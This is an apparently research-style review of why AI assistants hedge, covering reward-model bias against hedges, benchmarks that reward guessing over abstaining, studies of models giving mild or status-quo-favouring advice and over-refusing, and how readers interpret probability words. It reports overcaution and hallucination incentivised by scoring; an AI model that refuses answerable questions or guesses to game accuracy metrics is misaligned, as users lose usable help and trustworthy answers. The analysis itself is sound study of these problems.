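Training can turn a mild preference among judges into a large change in how often an assistant hedges. If judges see the same answer with and without a hedge and choose the plain version 55% of the time, the reward model will score the plain version about 0.2 higher. When developers train the assistant on these scores, a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the odds of the plain wording by e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise about sevenfold, and an assistant that used to hedge half of its answers would hedge only 12% of them.

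The reward model also receives only the text of an answer, so it must be able to identify doubtful answers from that text to favour hedges in the right places.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined how models available in 2023 used "weakeners", such as "I think it's", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain it's". When models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families were asked to express their confidence, versions without preference training used more weakeners than strengtheners, while versions with preference training used more strengtheners.

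The researchers then used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score responses to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. By the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened statements would mean judges prefer the plain version 99.7% of the time.

The human judges were far less one-sided than the reward model. In the preference data behind it, weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and in direct comparisons annotators chose weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones. Annotators did not particularly favor certainty either, since strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The reward model seems to have amplified a small human bias against weakeners. But Zhou and colleagues gave it openings such as "I think it's" instead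 of whole answers, and a reward model may score such fragments oddly.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in newer reward models. It tested five, including the one then leading RewardBench2, a standard comparison of reward models. For each question, it compared plain answers with ones that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". By the paper's standard, a reward model that can identify the right answer should rank these as OpenAI's Model Spec does, with a plain right answer first and a plain wrong one last.

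The reward models often broke this order. They picked the right answer less often when it was hedged and the wrong answer wasn't than when neither was hedged. The drop averaged 22.6 percentage points and ranged from 9.4 to 30.6. The models also usually scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one.

To reduce this bias, Fein and colleagues altered how the reward models calculate their scores. A reward model first converts a text into a long list of numbers, *h*, and then computes the score from that list. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *p* that represents hedging. They removed the part of each list that lies in that direction:

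*h*(new) = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*

The table shows the effect on the reward model that led the ranking.

| How often it preferred | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hedged right answer to a plain wrong one | School mathematics | 26.5% | 68.1% |
| | Exams in 57 subjects | 46.3% | 73.0% |
| The hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one | School mathematics | 0.7% | 60.2% |
| | Exams in 57 subjects | 2.4% | 47.1% |

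After the change, the five models had an average penalty for hedging between −3.6 and 1.8 percentage points across all the questions. Their average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still preferred plain wording when they had ranked the right answer first, and mostly preferred hedged wording when they hadn't. This is close to what a developer would want, although better scores don't guarantee that an assistant trained on them will hedge better.

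Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random numerical confidence ratings to good and bad answers. Reward models gave higher scores to answers with higher confidence ratings, whether the answers were good or bad. The researchers then adjusted a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, and used it to train Llama 3 8B. Compared with ordinary preference training, this lowered the assistant's calibration error on school mathematics by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

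Training doesn't always make models sound too sure. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence, but they also saw models express less than 25% confidence in their chosen answer to a question with four options, where a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. Because they compared instruction-tuned models as released, they couldn't isolate what the preference judgements contributed.

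### Tests that reward guessing

The tests that developers use to compare models also encourage unwarranted answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty, and compares models to students who guess on a hard exam. A later version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

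If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and leaves the rest blank, it scores 60. If it guesses on the other 40, with a 25% chance of getting each one right, it averages 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the model that guesses higher, and a developer who picks the version with the best score will pick it too.

Subtracting three points for each wrong answer would reverse this. The guesser would score 70 − 90 = −20 on average, while the model that left blanks would still score 60. With that penalty, an answer with a probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 on average, so answering is better than leaving a blank only when *p* is above 75%.

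Benchmarks that give some credit for expressing uncertainty may still reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that WildBench, which grades replies to real users, gives partial credit for expressing uncertainty. But its scoring guide suggests a lower grade for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor invented details.

OpenAI says in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that such errors aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The high rate of attempted answers in the preregistered study fits this argument. The five models answered 98.3% of the complete questions and got 39.1% of those answers wrong.

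The argument explains why models rarely say "I don't know" better than it explains why they rarely say "I think". A test that scores only accuracy penalizes a model for not answering, but it scores "I think it's Canberra" the same as "Canberra", so it neither encourages nor discourages hedging. The bias in reward models explains the missing hedges more directly.

### A judge that prefers hedges

Preference training can also make a model hedge more. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, observed this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that answers questions about images. They trained the model with direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers that an AI judge had rated. After they controlled for length, the preferred answers in these pairs contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones.

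After training, the model used 2.3 times as many hedges across three sets of questions. The share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55% on one set and from 79% to 98% on another. "Seems to be" became about four times as common. These are raw counts, so longer answers may explain part of the increase.

Newer AI judges have a similar preference. The researchers took 96 answers from the untrained model and, keeping the claims the same, changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each scored the edited answers 0.17 to 0.20 higher on average. Because the edits combined hedges with new openings, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

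Liang and colleagues treat this preference as a bias, but part of it may be reasonable. The judges had flagged 56% to 64% of the original answers as describing something that wasn't in the image. Under OpenAI's ranking, a hedge improves a wrong answer and makes a right one worse. Judges who think most of the answers are wrong could then be right to score the hedged versions slightly higher on average. The preference is a fault if it also raises the scores of correct claims, but the average score doesn't show whether it does.

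The researchers also tried choosing the preferred answer by how well the image supported it. With these labels, preferred and rejected answers contained almost the same number of hedges, in a ratio of 1.02 to 1. The extra hedging therefore seems to have come from the AI judge's preferences, since the same training method would have done little to encourage hedging with the image-based labels.

Whether preference training increases or reduces hedging depends on who or what judges the answers. The human annotators in the older data slightly disliked expressions of doubt, and several reward models penalize them heavily. AI judges that check descriptions of images for invented details seem to favor them. A model can learn to hedge more or less without learning which of its answers are doubtful. On short factual questions, the five models hedged only 11.1% of the answers they got right, and most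 reward models would lower that figure, so there is little support for the claim that alignment training makes models hedge answers they know.

### A test that would settle the question

The developer of a leading proprietary model could settle the question for that model by comparing versions from before and after preference training. Both versions would answer the same factual questions under ordinary users' settings, without being asked to express uncertainty. Researchers would then record how often each version hedged when it was right and when it was wrong, counting probability words such as "likely" as hedges.

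The most useful comparison would cover questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training. If it hedged more of those answers after training, the training would have made it vaguer about facts it already had right. On questions it got wrong both times, fewer hedges after training would mean that users got fewer warnings about wrong answers. Repeating the training and changing only the judge would show how much of the difference came from the judge.

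Such a test needs many questions, because good models make few mistakes. A model that is right 95% of the time gives only about 50 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. If it hedged a quarter of those wrong answers, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. With 10,000 questions, the margin would be about 4 points. Outside researchers can already run the test on open models whose developers publish both versions. Leng and colleagues used one such model, Tulu 2, to compare stated confidence before and after preference training. For the leading proprietary models, researchers would need the companies to give them access to the earlier versions.

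## How much assistants hedge when asked what to do

Complaints that AI assistants won't commit themselves are often about requests for advice, such as whether to leave a partner or confront a boss. In most of the tests described here, the assistants recommended something, but they often hedged the wording, chose a mild course of action, or favoured whatever was already in place.

An assistant can hedge its wording, recommend the cautious option or recommend nothing, and these are separate behaviours. Suppose the traveller with the tight connection asks which flight to take. "You might want to take the later flight" is hedged, but the traveller can act on it. "Take the later flight" is a cautious recommendation without a hedge, and the traveller who follows it may spend €90 for nothing. "Both flights have their advantages, so think about what matters most to you" recommends nothing, although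 it contains no "might" or "perhaps". A researcher who only counts such words will flag the first answer and miss the third, which doesn't help the traveller choose.

### Relationship advice from models and from strangers

On the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice, people describe their problems and strangers reply and vote on the replies. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 11,565 of these posts to four inexpensive models and compared each answer with the highest-voted reply of reasonable length. The prompts contained only the text of the post, so the models could advise, comfort or ask questions.

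The comparison relies on counting words. The certainty ratio is the share of words like "definitely" among all words that express either certainty or doubt. The leave ratio does the same for words about leaving ("break up", "walk away") and words about staying ("work on", "compromise"):

leave ratio = leave words ÷ (leave words + stay words)

| Source of the advice | Certainty ratio | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 posts where most commenters favoured leaving |
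|---|---|---|---|
| Top replies | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models used terms like "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did, but were less likely to conclude that the person should leave. In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top reply called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1 nano called her frustration understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

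These ratios are rough because they are based on counting words. "Communicate" counts as a word for staying, even in advice about how to announce a break-up, and "never" counts as a sign of certainty, even in "he never helps". A leave ratio of 0.40 therefore doesn't mean that a model recommended leaving in 40% of its answers. Two people who read 50 pairs of answers judged the human reply more favourable to leaving in 76% of them, so the direction of the difference is fairly reliable, but its size is uncertain.

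Van Nuenen relies most on the 153 posts where at least 70% of the commenters used the language of leaving. The gap between the models and the commenters was 0.30 to 0.53 on these posts, compared with 0.18 to 0.38 on all posts. If the models were cautious because they were unsure, the gap should have been smaller in such clear cases. Van Nuenen concludes that there is a limit to how directive the models will be, however clear the situation is.

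The figures support a weaker conclusion. All four models used more of the language of leaving on the clear posts, with increases of 0.14 to 0.20, so they responded to the difference. Some of the growth in the gap between commenters and models was also inevitable, because van Nuenen picked these posts for the commenters' agreement about leaving, which guarantees a high ratio only for the commenters.

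Another of van Nuenen's comparisons avoids this problem by using 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving some kind of harm. On these posts, the top replies had a leave ratio of 0.64 and the models averaged 0.39. That gap of 0.25 is close to the average of 0.28 across all posts. The models seem to be milder than the forum by a similar amount whether or not they recognise harm, which is still evidence against the idea that uncertainty explains their caution.

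### Whether the forum is a fair standard

Voting on the forum rewards blunt and confident replies, so the top comment is probably more extreme than what a friend or counsellor would say. Van Nuenen uses the forum as a baseline for comparison, not as a model of good advice. Commenters hear only one side of the story, can't check whether the person has money or somewhere to go, and seldom learn what happened afterwards.

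Agreement among the forum's readers is imperfect evidence that a case is clear. Controlling behaviour accounts for 28% of the posts with strong agreement but 8% of all posts, and readers rarely agree on posts about family conflict or cultural differences. Regular readers may agree most readily on stories they have seen many times. The study found that these models are milder than the forum, but it doesn't show that they are too mild, because it didn't follow any of the people who posted.

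Mild advice can still be bad. If a woman says her husband times her shopping, telling her to "have an open conversation about boundaries" is good advice only if he will respond well. An assistant that is unsure about the marriage could say that his behaviour sounds controlling and firmly recommend calling a domestic violence helpline before raising the subject with him. Calling makes sense whether or not she eventually leaves.

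Developers sometimes want their assistants to hold back a recommendation. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that ChatGPT should respond to a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" by asking questions and helping the user weigh the pros and cons, rather than by giving an answer. This approach fits the argument that such questions have no single answer until the user supplies the missing facts and preferences.

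A model that gives no recommendation on a break-up may therefore be doing what its developer intended. OpenAI's policy can't explain the forum results by itself, because the three models from other companies were also milder than the commenters. The policy also lets an assistant that won't say "leave him" take a position on smaller points, such as which of the user's reasons seems strongest or what would have to change for staying to make sense.

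### Answers that matched none of the options

Some answers send the user elsewhere or give no usable advice. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao et al., 2026) found examples of both in a test of eight models on 10,000 everyday dilemmas written in Chinese. Each model described what it would do in each situation and why. Two models, one of them among the eight tested, then compared each answer with four courses of action that the researchers had prepared.

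A few answers matched none of the four, and the researchers read 100 of them. In 62% of those, the model directed the user to a formal channel such as the police or the courts. The other 38% contained general moral statements but no steps to follow.

These selected cases were not typical. Answers that matched no option made up about 1% of a model's output on average, ranging from 0.47% for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.54% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6. If the 100 were representative of that 1%, about six in every thousand answers were unmatched referrals and about four were unusable generalities.

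The remaining 99% of answers weren't necessarily firm. An answer could match several options, so a model could pass by recommending a little of everything. Some options were passive, such as staying silent to keep a job. The instructions also required the models to say what they would do, which an ordinary user may not think to ask.

The checklists that Hao and colleagues used for scoring give better evidence about typical answers. Each option had about thirteen points that a thorough answer would cover. The models were somewhat better at explaining why a course of action was right than at explaining how to follow it. They averaged 63 to 64 out of 100 on points about justification and responsibility, and 52 to 53 on whether and how the user could carry out the advice.

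A referral can be good advice if the person it leads to can help. In one of the dilemmas, a lawyer at a property company wants broken security cameras repaired after a series of burglaries. The lawyer explains that the company has closed its whistleblowing channel and that the regulators are corrupt. Advising the lawyer to report the problem to the authorities would ignore what the lawyer said about the regulators. Hao and colleagues interpret the referrals as a way of minimising liability, but the answers alone can't show why the models make these referrals.

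### Models that commit too readily

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, worry that assistants commit too readily to one reading of an unclear situation. They wrote 24 questions about social situations that nobody could settle from the facts given, such as a supervisor who has seemed cold in two recent meetings. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered all of them in March 2025. In 63 of the 72 answers, the model recommended an action that, in the researchers' view, assumed one reading of the situation, often after admitting that it was uncertain.

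In 63 of the 72 answers, the model hedged with words such as "maybe" but still favoured one explanation. Asked whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini leaned towards one explanation and recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation".

Yuan and colleagues object that such answers make an open question feel settled. But talking to the friend makes sense under both explanations, because a friend who forgot the debt will be reminded and one who is avoiding the subject may reveal it. Like the plumber's inspection of the boiler, the conversation is an easy way to learn more. An assistant can therefore reasonably hedge about why the friend hasn't paid while firmly recommending the conversation.

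Gemini gave such advice in all 24 of its answers, GPT-4o in 23 and Claude in 16. Claude hedged while favouring one explanation in 22 of its 24 answers. By these counts, at most 3 of the 72 answers avoided both behaviours, but the paper reports 9, so at least one of its figures must be wrong. One researcher coded all the answers, and the models are now old. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that assistants refuse to say what to do.

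Models commit even more readily when they have to choose from a list. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) described two patients who needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. A model could choose either patient or flip a coin. The models almost never chose the coin, though people did so fairly often. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models but still much less than people.

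The models rarely chose the option even when it was renamed "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". All of these models are at least a generation old.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four small open models on 3,960 decisions by people who had been allowed to flip a coin. Before training, the models never used the coin. Afterwards they used it often, but in more than 60% of the cases where they did, the person had chosen a patient. They also failed to use it in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. As with hedges on questions of fact, making the models express more doubt was easier than making them express it in the right places.

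The format of these tests probably explains part of the difference from the relationship forum. The kidney prompt required a choice in a fixed form, while van Nuenen's prompt included no specific request. Someone who describes a problem without asking a clear question may get sympathy and a list of considerations from a model that would choose at once if given two options.

### Firm answers that favour the status quo

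An assistant that always gives a firm answer can still favor existing plans over new ones. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study in which Seth Wynes and two colleagues asked 11 models more than 7,500 questions about cars, recipes, home heating and climate-related policy. When advising on policy, the models said yes to 70% of existing plans and 34% of new plans of the same kind.

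Those two percentages come from six of the models, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). In one example, a political staffer asked whether to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

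The researchers presented every trade-off in both versions, at each whole percentage from 1 to 100. A model that judged only the trade-off would approve the same number of plans in both versions. The approval rates were 70% and 34%, so the advice must have changed in at least 36 of every 100 pairs. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because somebody has already paid to set them up and repealing them would also cost money. But a staffer who is told "keep it" can't tell how much of the advice is based on the policy's effect on the birds and how much on the fact that the policy already exists.

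The bias was clearer in some kinds of advice than in others. Wynes and his colleagues found no strong sign of it for recipes or home heating. The models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative. Knowing that the old car was electric is also useful to the assistant, since the owner probably has somewhere to charge the next one.

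*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar preference in 218 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. The first version asks whether to tell the friend to go ahead, and the second asks whether to stop a friend who is about to do it. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second, so its answers seem to reflect a preference for doing nothing rather than for either outcome. The table shows how often this happened in three families of open models, with each model's size in billions of parameters.

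| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12B) | 29.8% (27B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8B) | 11.0% (70B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% (9B) | 16.5% (27B) |

The larger model in each family did this less often. Of the two proprietary models, GPT-4o mini chose inaction both times in 45.0% of the dilemmas and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 6.3%. But Gemini recommended action both times in 22.7%, and answering that way is just as inconsistent as choosing inaction both times.

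These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary moral questions, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. The eight models averaged about 30% on the selected dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample from the full set of 657.

The test also can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no", because doing nothing was always the "no" answer. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports an experiment in which models endorsed inaction more often than people did, and also leaned towards "no" even when a logically equivalent question called for "yes". A habit of saying "no" could explain part of the Waterloo result, since "no" meant leaving things alone in both versions of the turbine question.

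Wynes suggests that users ask a chatbot to argue for doing something new. Users can also ask about the same choice twice, starting from a different option each time. If changing a booking costs only the difference in fare, the traveller could say "I've booked the short connection, should I switch?" in one conversation and "I've booked the later flight, should I switch?" in another. If the assistant recommends keeping the booking both times, its advice is little help in choosing between the flights.

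### Asking for fewer caveats

Developers have responded to complaints about hedging. OpenAI's March 2026 update, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, was meant to reduce caveats. In its announcement, the company says users had found the previous version too ready to refuse questions it could answer safely. It also promises less "overly declarative phrasing", so it wasn't simply trying to make the model sound more certain. The Decoder reports that the new version did slightly worse than its predecessor on HealthBench, a test of health-related answers. Many things change between versions of a model, so the reduction in caveats may not have caused the lower score.

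Users can also reduce hedging by changing their prompts. When van Nuenen told the models to answer 500 of the posts as a forum commenter would, the gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in the language of leaving by 38%. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) is a pilot study of 900 responses from three small models. On questions of opinion, the average hedging score was 2.38 out of 4 when the prompt invited caveats and 0.43 when it demanded a straight answer. The pilot didn't measure whether the answers were any good.

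A model can meet a demand for "no maybes" just by leaving out "probably". A traveller would learn more by asking how likely they are to miss their flight and what the assistant would do given that risk.

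## What readers take hedge words to mean, and whether numbers do better

"You are likely to make it" helps the traveller with the tight connection only if the traveller can guess what "likely" means. Psychologists have asked people to assign probabilities to such words since the 1960s. People mostly agree on how to rank the words but disagree on the probabilities, and the same word can mean different things in a weather forecast and a doctor's office.

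### How people turn words into numbers

In 1985 the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten asked 32 academics and graduate students what probabilities they attached to common phrases. Each person's answers were fairly consistent but differed a good deal from other people's. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) cites later work by Wallsten and Mandeep Dhami, who argued that everyone has a stable vocabulary of their own. Most people don't realise that these vocabularies differ, so they have no reason to ask what a speaker meant.

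A single number can't show how vague a word is, so Wallsten, Budescu and their colleagues used membership functions from fuzzy set theory. A membership function gives every probability a score from 0 to 1 for how well a word fits it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, built theirs from three answers per person. If a reader says that "likely" means at least 55%, at most 85% and typically 70%, the score rises in a straight line from 0 at 55% to 1 at 70%, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 85%. A probability of 60% then scores (60 − 55) ÷ (70 − 55) = 0.33. Averaging each word's triangles across readers shows at which probabilities another word becomes a better fit.

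Vogel and colleagues combined 21 studies, published between 1967 and 2018, of how people interpret 35 expressions of probability. The average interpretations were spread fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. Individual readers differed even more. In one study, readers' interpretations of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

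The table shows five common expressions from a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, with figures from *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

| Expression | Median reading | Spread | Median plus or minus the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 10.9 points | 84–100% |
| Likely | 70% | 11.3 points | 59–81% |
| Probably | 70% | 12.9 points | 57–83% |
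| About even | 50% | 4.9 points | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 15.0 points | 5–35% |

"Likely" and "probably" are almost interchangeable. "Unlikely" overlaps heavily with "probably not", which had a median of 25%. "About even" is the most precise of the five, probably because it is nearly a number.

The meaning of "possible" is less settled. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled human readings of 115 expressions and put "possible" at 46%, "very likely" at 85% and "unlikely" at 20%. An older summary of 20 studies by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz put "possible" at about 37%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, explain that some readers take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, so the 37% average matches few readers' interpretations.

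"Likely" is an especially poor word to use with the traveller, because the median reader takes it to mean a 70% chance of catching the flight. That leaves a 30% risk of missing it, which is exactly the traveller's threshold for action. Given the same advice, readers who take the word to mean less than 70% would buy the later flight, and those who take it to mean more would keep the short connection. "You are unlikely to miss it" works better, but readers who take it to mean a 5% risk would still choose differently from those who take it to mean 35%.

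Disagreement among readers costs accuracy even when their average reading is right. If an event has probability *p*, and the readings have an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, the expected Brier score across readers is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*m* − *p*)² + *s*²

Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the adviser calls it "unlikely". The first term is 0.16 and the second is zero. If the spread in the table is a standard deviation, the third term is 0.15² = 0.0225, which makes the score 14% worse. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts to seven categories caused a loss of only about 1%, but they assumed that readers knew exactly what each category meant.

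Some shared vocabulary may still be possible. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a review of medical studies, found five terms that laypeople and health professionals read reliably. Vogel and colleagues also cite a comparison of British, Greek and Malaysian readers, who ranked 23 expressions in a similar order but gave them quite different numbers. Words are fairly safe for saying that one risk is bigger than another, which is sometimes all a user needs to know.

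### What changes the reading

Surveys usually present hedge words on their own, but an assistant uses them in statements about particular subjects. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, notes that some studies question whether even one person interprets a hedge word consistently, because context affects the interpretation so much.

The probability people attach to a hedge word depends partly on how common the event is. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* asked 19 professional forecasters what "likely" means when they say that someone is likely to trigger an avalanche. Ten put it at 50% or less, including one who put it at 8 slopes in 100. This may be because avalanches are rare, and some forecasters therefore consider even a 10% chance high. People who use the forecasts took "likely" to mean anything from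 below 10% to 100%. Wallsten and his colleagues had found a similar effect with everyday weather. Readers gave the same phrase a higher number when they thought the event was common.

This is a problem for someone asking for advice. To interpret "likely", the traveller needs a rough idea of how often people miss connections like this one, but they asked the assistant because they didn't know.

Severity also affects how people interpret probability words. In a 1990 study by Elke Weber and Denis Hilton, 85 students read these words in descriptions of illnesses and tended to give a word a higher number when the illness was more serious. Serious illnesses also tend to be rarer, which lowers the number, so the two influences are hard to separate outside an experiment. For this reason, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues reported mild and severe outcomes separately in their 2021 review of health studies,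 *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*.

Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert proposed in 2006 that politeness explains much of the severity effect. They asked people to imagine a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop either insomnia or deafness. People were more likely to interpret the word as tact when the condition was deafness, and those who did gave higher probabilities. These people seem to have reasoned that a kind doctor would say "possibly" even if deafness was quite probable.

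A user who expects an assistant to soften bad news may take a hedge word to mean a higher risk than it literally states. This correction is sometimes justified. Andreadis and colleagues cite a study in which polite speakers generally conveyed lower risks than blunter ones. But if the assistant meant the word literally, the user will overestimate the risk.

Two phrases can also express the same probability but suggest different actions. "There is a small chance you will miss the flight" and "You are unlikely to miss the flight" could both describe a 15% risk, but the first draws attention to missing the flight and the second to catching it.

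The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun tested this effect in 1999. Their participants advised a friend with migraine about a new and fairly expensive treatment. Some read that there was "some possibility" it would help, and others read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help. About nine in ten of the first group recommended the treatment, compared with about a third of the second, although the two phrases suggested similar probabilities of roughly 30%.

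An assistant can therefore steer a choice without appearing to recommend anything. At a 15% risk, the traveller's expected loss from the short connection is €45, so the €90 flight isn't worth buying. A traveller who is told "There is a small chance that you miss it" might buy the flight anyway. If the assistant gives the figure and then says what it would do, the decision depends less on the tone of a phrase.

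### The climate panel's vocabulary

One remedy for disagreement about what hedge words mean is to define each one as a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability above 66%, "very likely" for one above 90%, "unlikely" for one below 33% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%.

Budescu and his colleagues tested how well this works by showing people eight sentences from the panel's reports, such as one saying that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. One group could click a link to the table of definitions, while the other saw the numerical range in brackets after each hedge word. Wintle and colleagues report that people's interpretations matched the official meaning 27% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second. People in the first group opened the table only about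 one time in eight.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that readers took the panel's words for high probabilities to mean lower numbers than intended, and its words for low probabilities to mean higher ones. The numbers they gave for different words overlapped a great deal, and some readers reversed the official order.

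Part of the mismatch comes from the panel's definitions. In the studies pooled by Duan and colleagues, readers took "very likely" to mean 85% on average, but the panel defines it as 90% or above, so a reader with the average interpretation would count as wrong. The panel's ranges also overlap, since anything above 90% is both "likely" and "very likely", and readers may not expect that.

Wintle and colleagues repeated the experiment with 924 people and the seven-term scale of the US intelligence agencies, whose ranges don't overlap. Participants read sentences from intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of what the writers meant. The main score was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, divided by the total span of the two. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. A participant who answered 1–15% would score 53%, because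 the two ranges overlap by 10 points and together span 19.

The average score was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the numerical range appeared in brackets beside them. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when the reader hovered over the word, helped much less. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed the box. People did worst with "unlikely", followed by "very unlikely", "likely" and "very likely".

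The bracketed range was practically the answer, so an average of 66% is lower than one might expect. Budescu and his colleagues suggest that some people adjust official figures to fit what they already believe. The experiments measured only whether people understood the writers, and nobody had to act on what they read.

Even a reader who understands the definition may not learn enough to decide. A traveller who is told they will "likely (66–100%)" catch the flight knows only that the risk of missing it is between 0% and 34%, so they can't tell whether it is above or below the 30% threshold. An assistant that has an estimate should put it in the brackets, as in "likely (about 85%)", because the word's full range is useful mainly to writers who have nothing more exact.

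Organisations also define the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% at EFSA and 60–90% at NATO, and Eikema and colleagues trained their models to use it for 55–70%. An assistant that used one of these scales without giving the numbers would mislead readers who knew another.

The gap between what a hedge word officially means and what readers take it to mean is widest on European drug labels. The European Commission's guidelines reserve "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of patients. Across the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, laypeople took the word to mean 10% on average, at least 100 times the defined rate. A patient who reads "rare" this way, and who would accept at most a 1% chance of a certain side effect, would turn down a drug whose label calls that side effect "rare", although the real chance is at most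 0.1%.

### People and models as readers

Language models also have to interpret these words, for example when a user pastes in a medical report and asks what it means. In 2024 Catarina Belem and colleagues compared the numbers that models and people attach to probability words. According to Petridis and colleagues, the models' numbers were broadly similar to people's but depended heavily on whether the model treated the statement as true. Given "My sister thinks it is likely that sharks are mammals", a model should report the sister's confidence, but the models tended to give lower numbers for statements they treated as false and higher numbers for those they treated as true. People do this too, but much less.

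Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the expressions without the statements. The models ranked all 11 expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with people about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave the other expressions somewhat higher probabilities than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The probabilities given to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% for people and about 96% for models.

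If a model says that side effects are "unlikely" and means the same probability it would infer from reading the word, people will think the risk is slightly smaller than the model meant. The difference is a few percentage points, which matters only to someone near their decision threshold. The researchers found weak evidence that the difference is larger for negative words. They also note that their figures for people come from studies done long before today's assistants, so some of the difference could reflect changes in how people use the words.

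Some small models are inconsistent in what they take hedge words to mean. The researchers gave each model a percentage, asked for a word to express it, and later asked what percentage the word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B's were off by 28 points, worse than the error of about 25 points from answering 50% every time.

Whole sentences are harder to interpret than single words. Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate how confident various hedged answers sounded and compared its ratings with the average human rating. GPT-5 was typically off by about 13.5 points (the square root of the reported mean squared error), while a small program they had trained on human ratings was off by 7.

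The human average in this study makes people seem to agree more than they do. The researchers collected 50,000 ratings and kept 12,762, dropping those too far from the typical rating for the confidence level the sentence was meant to express. Some of the dropped ratings were careless, but others probably came from people who read the hedge differently.

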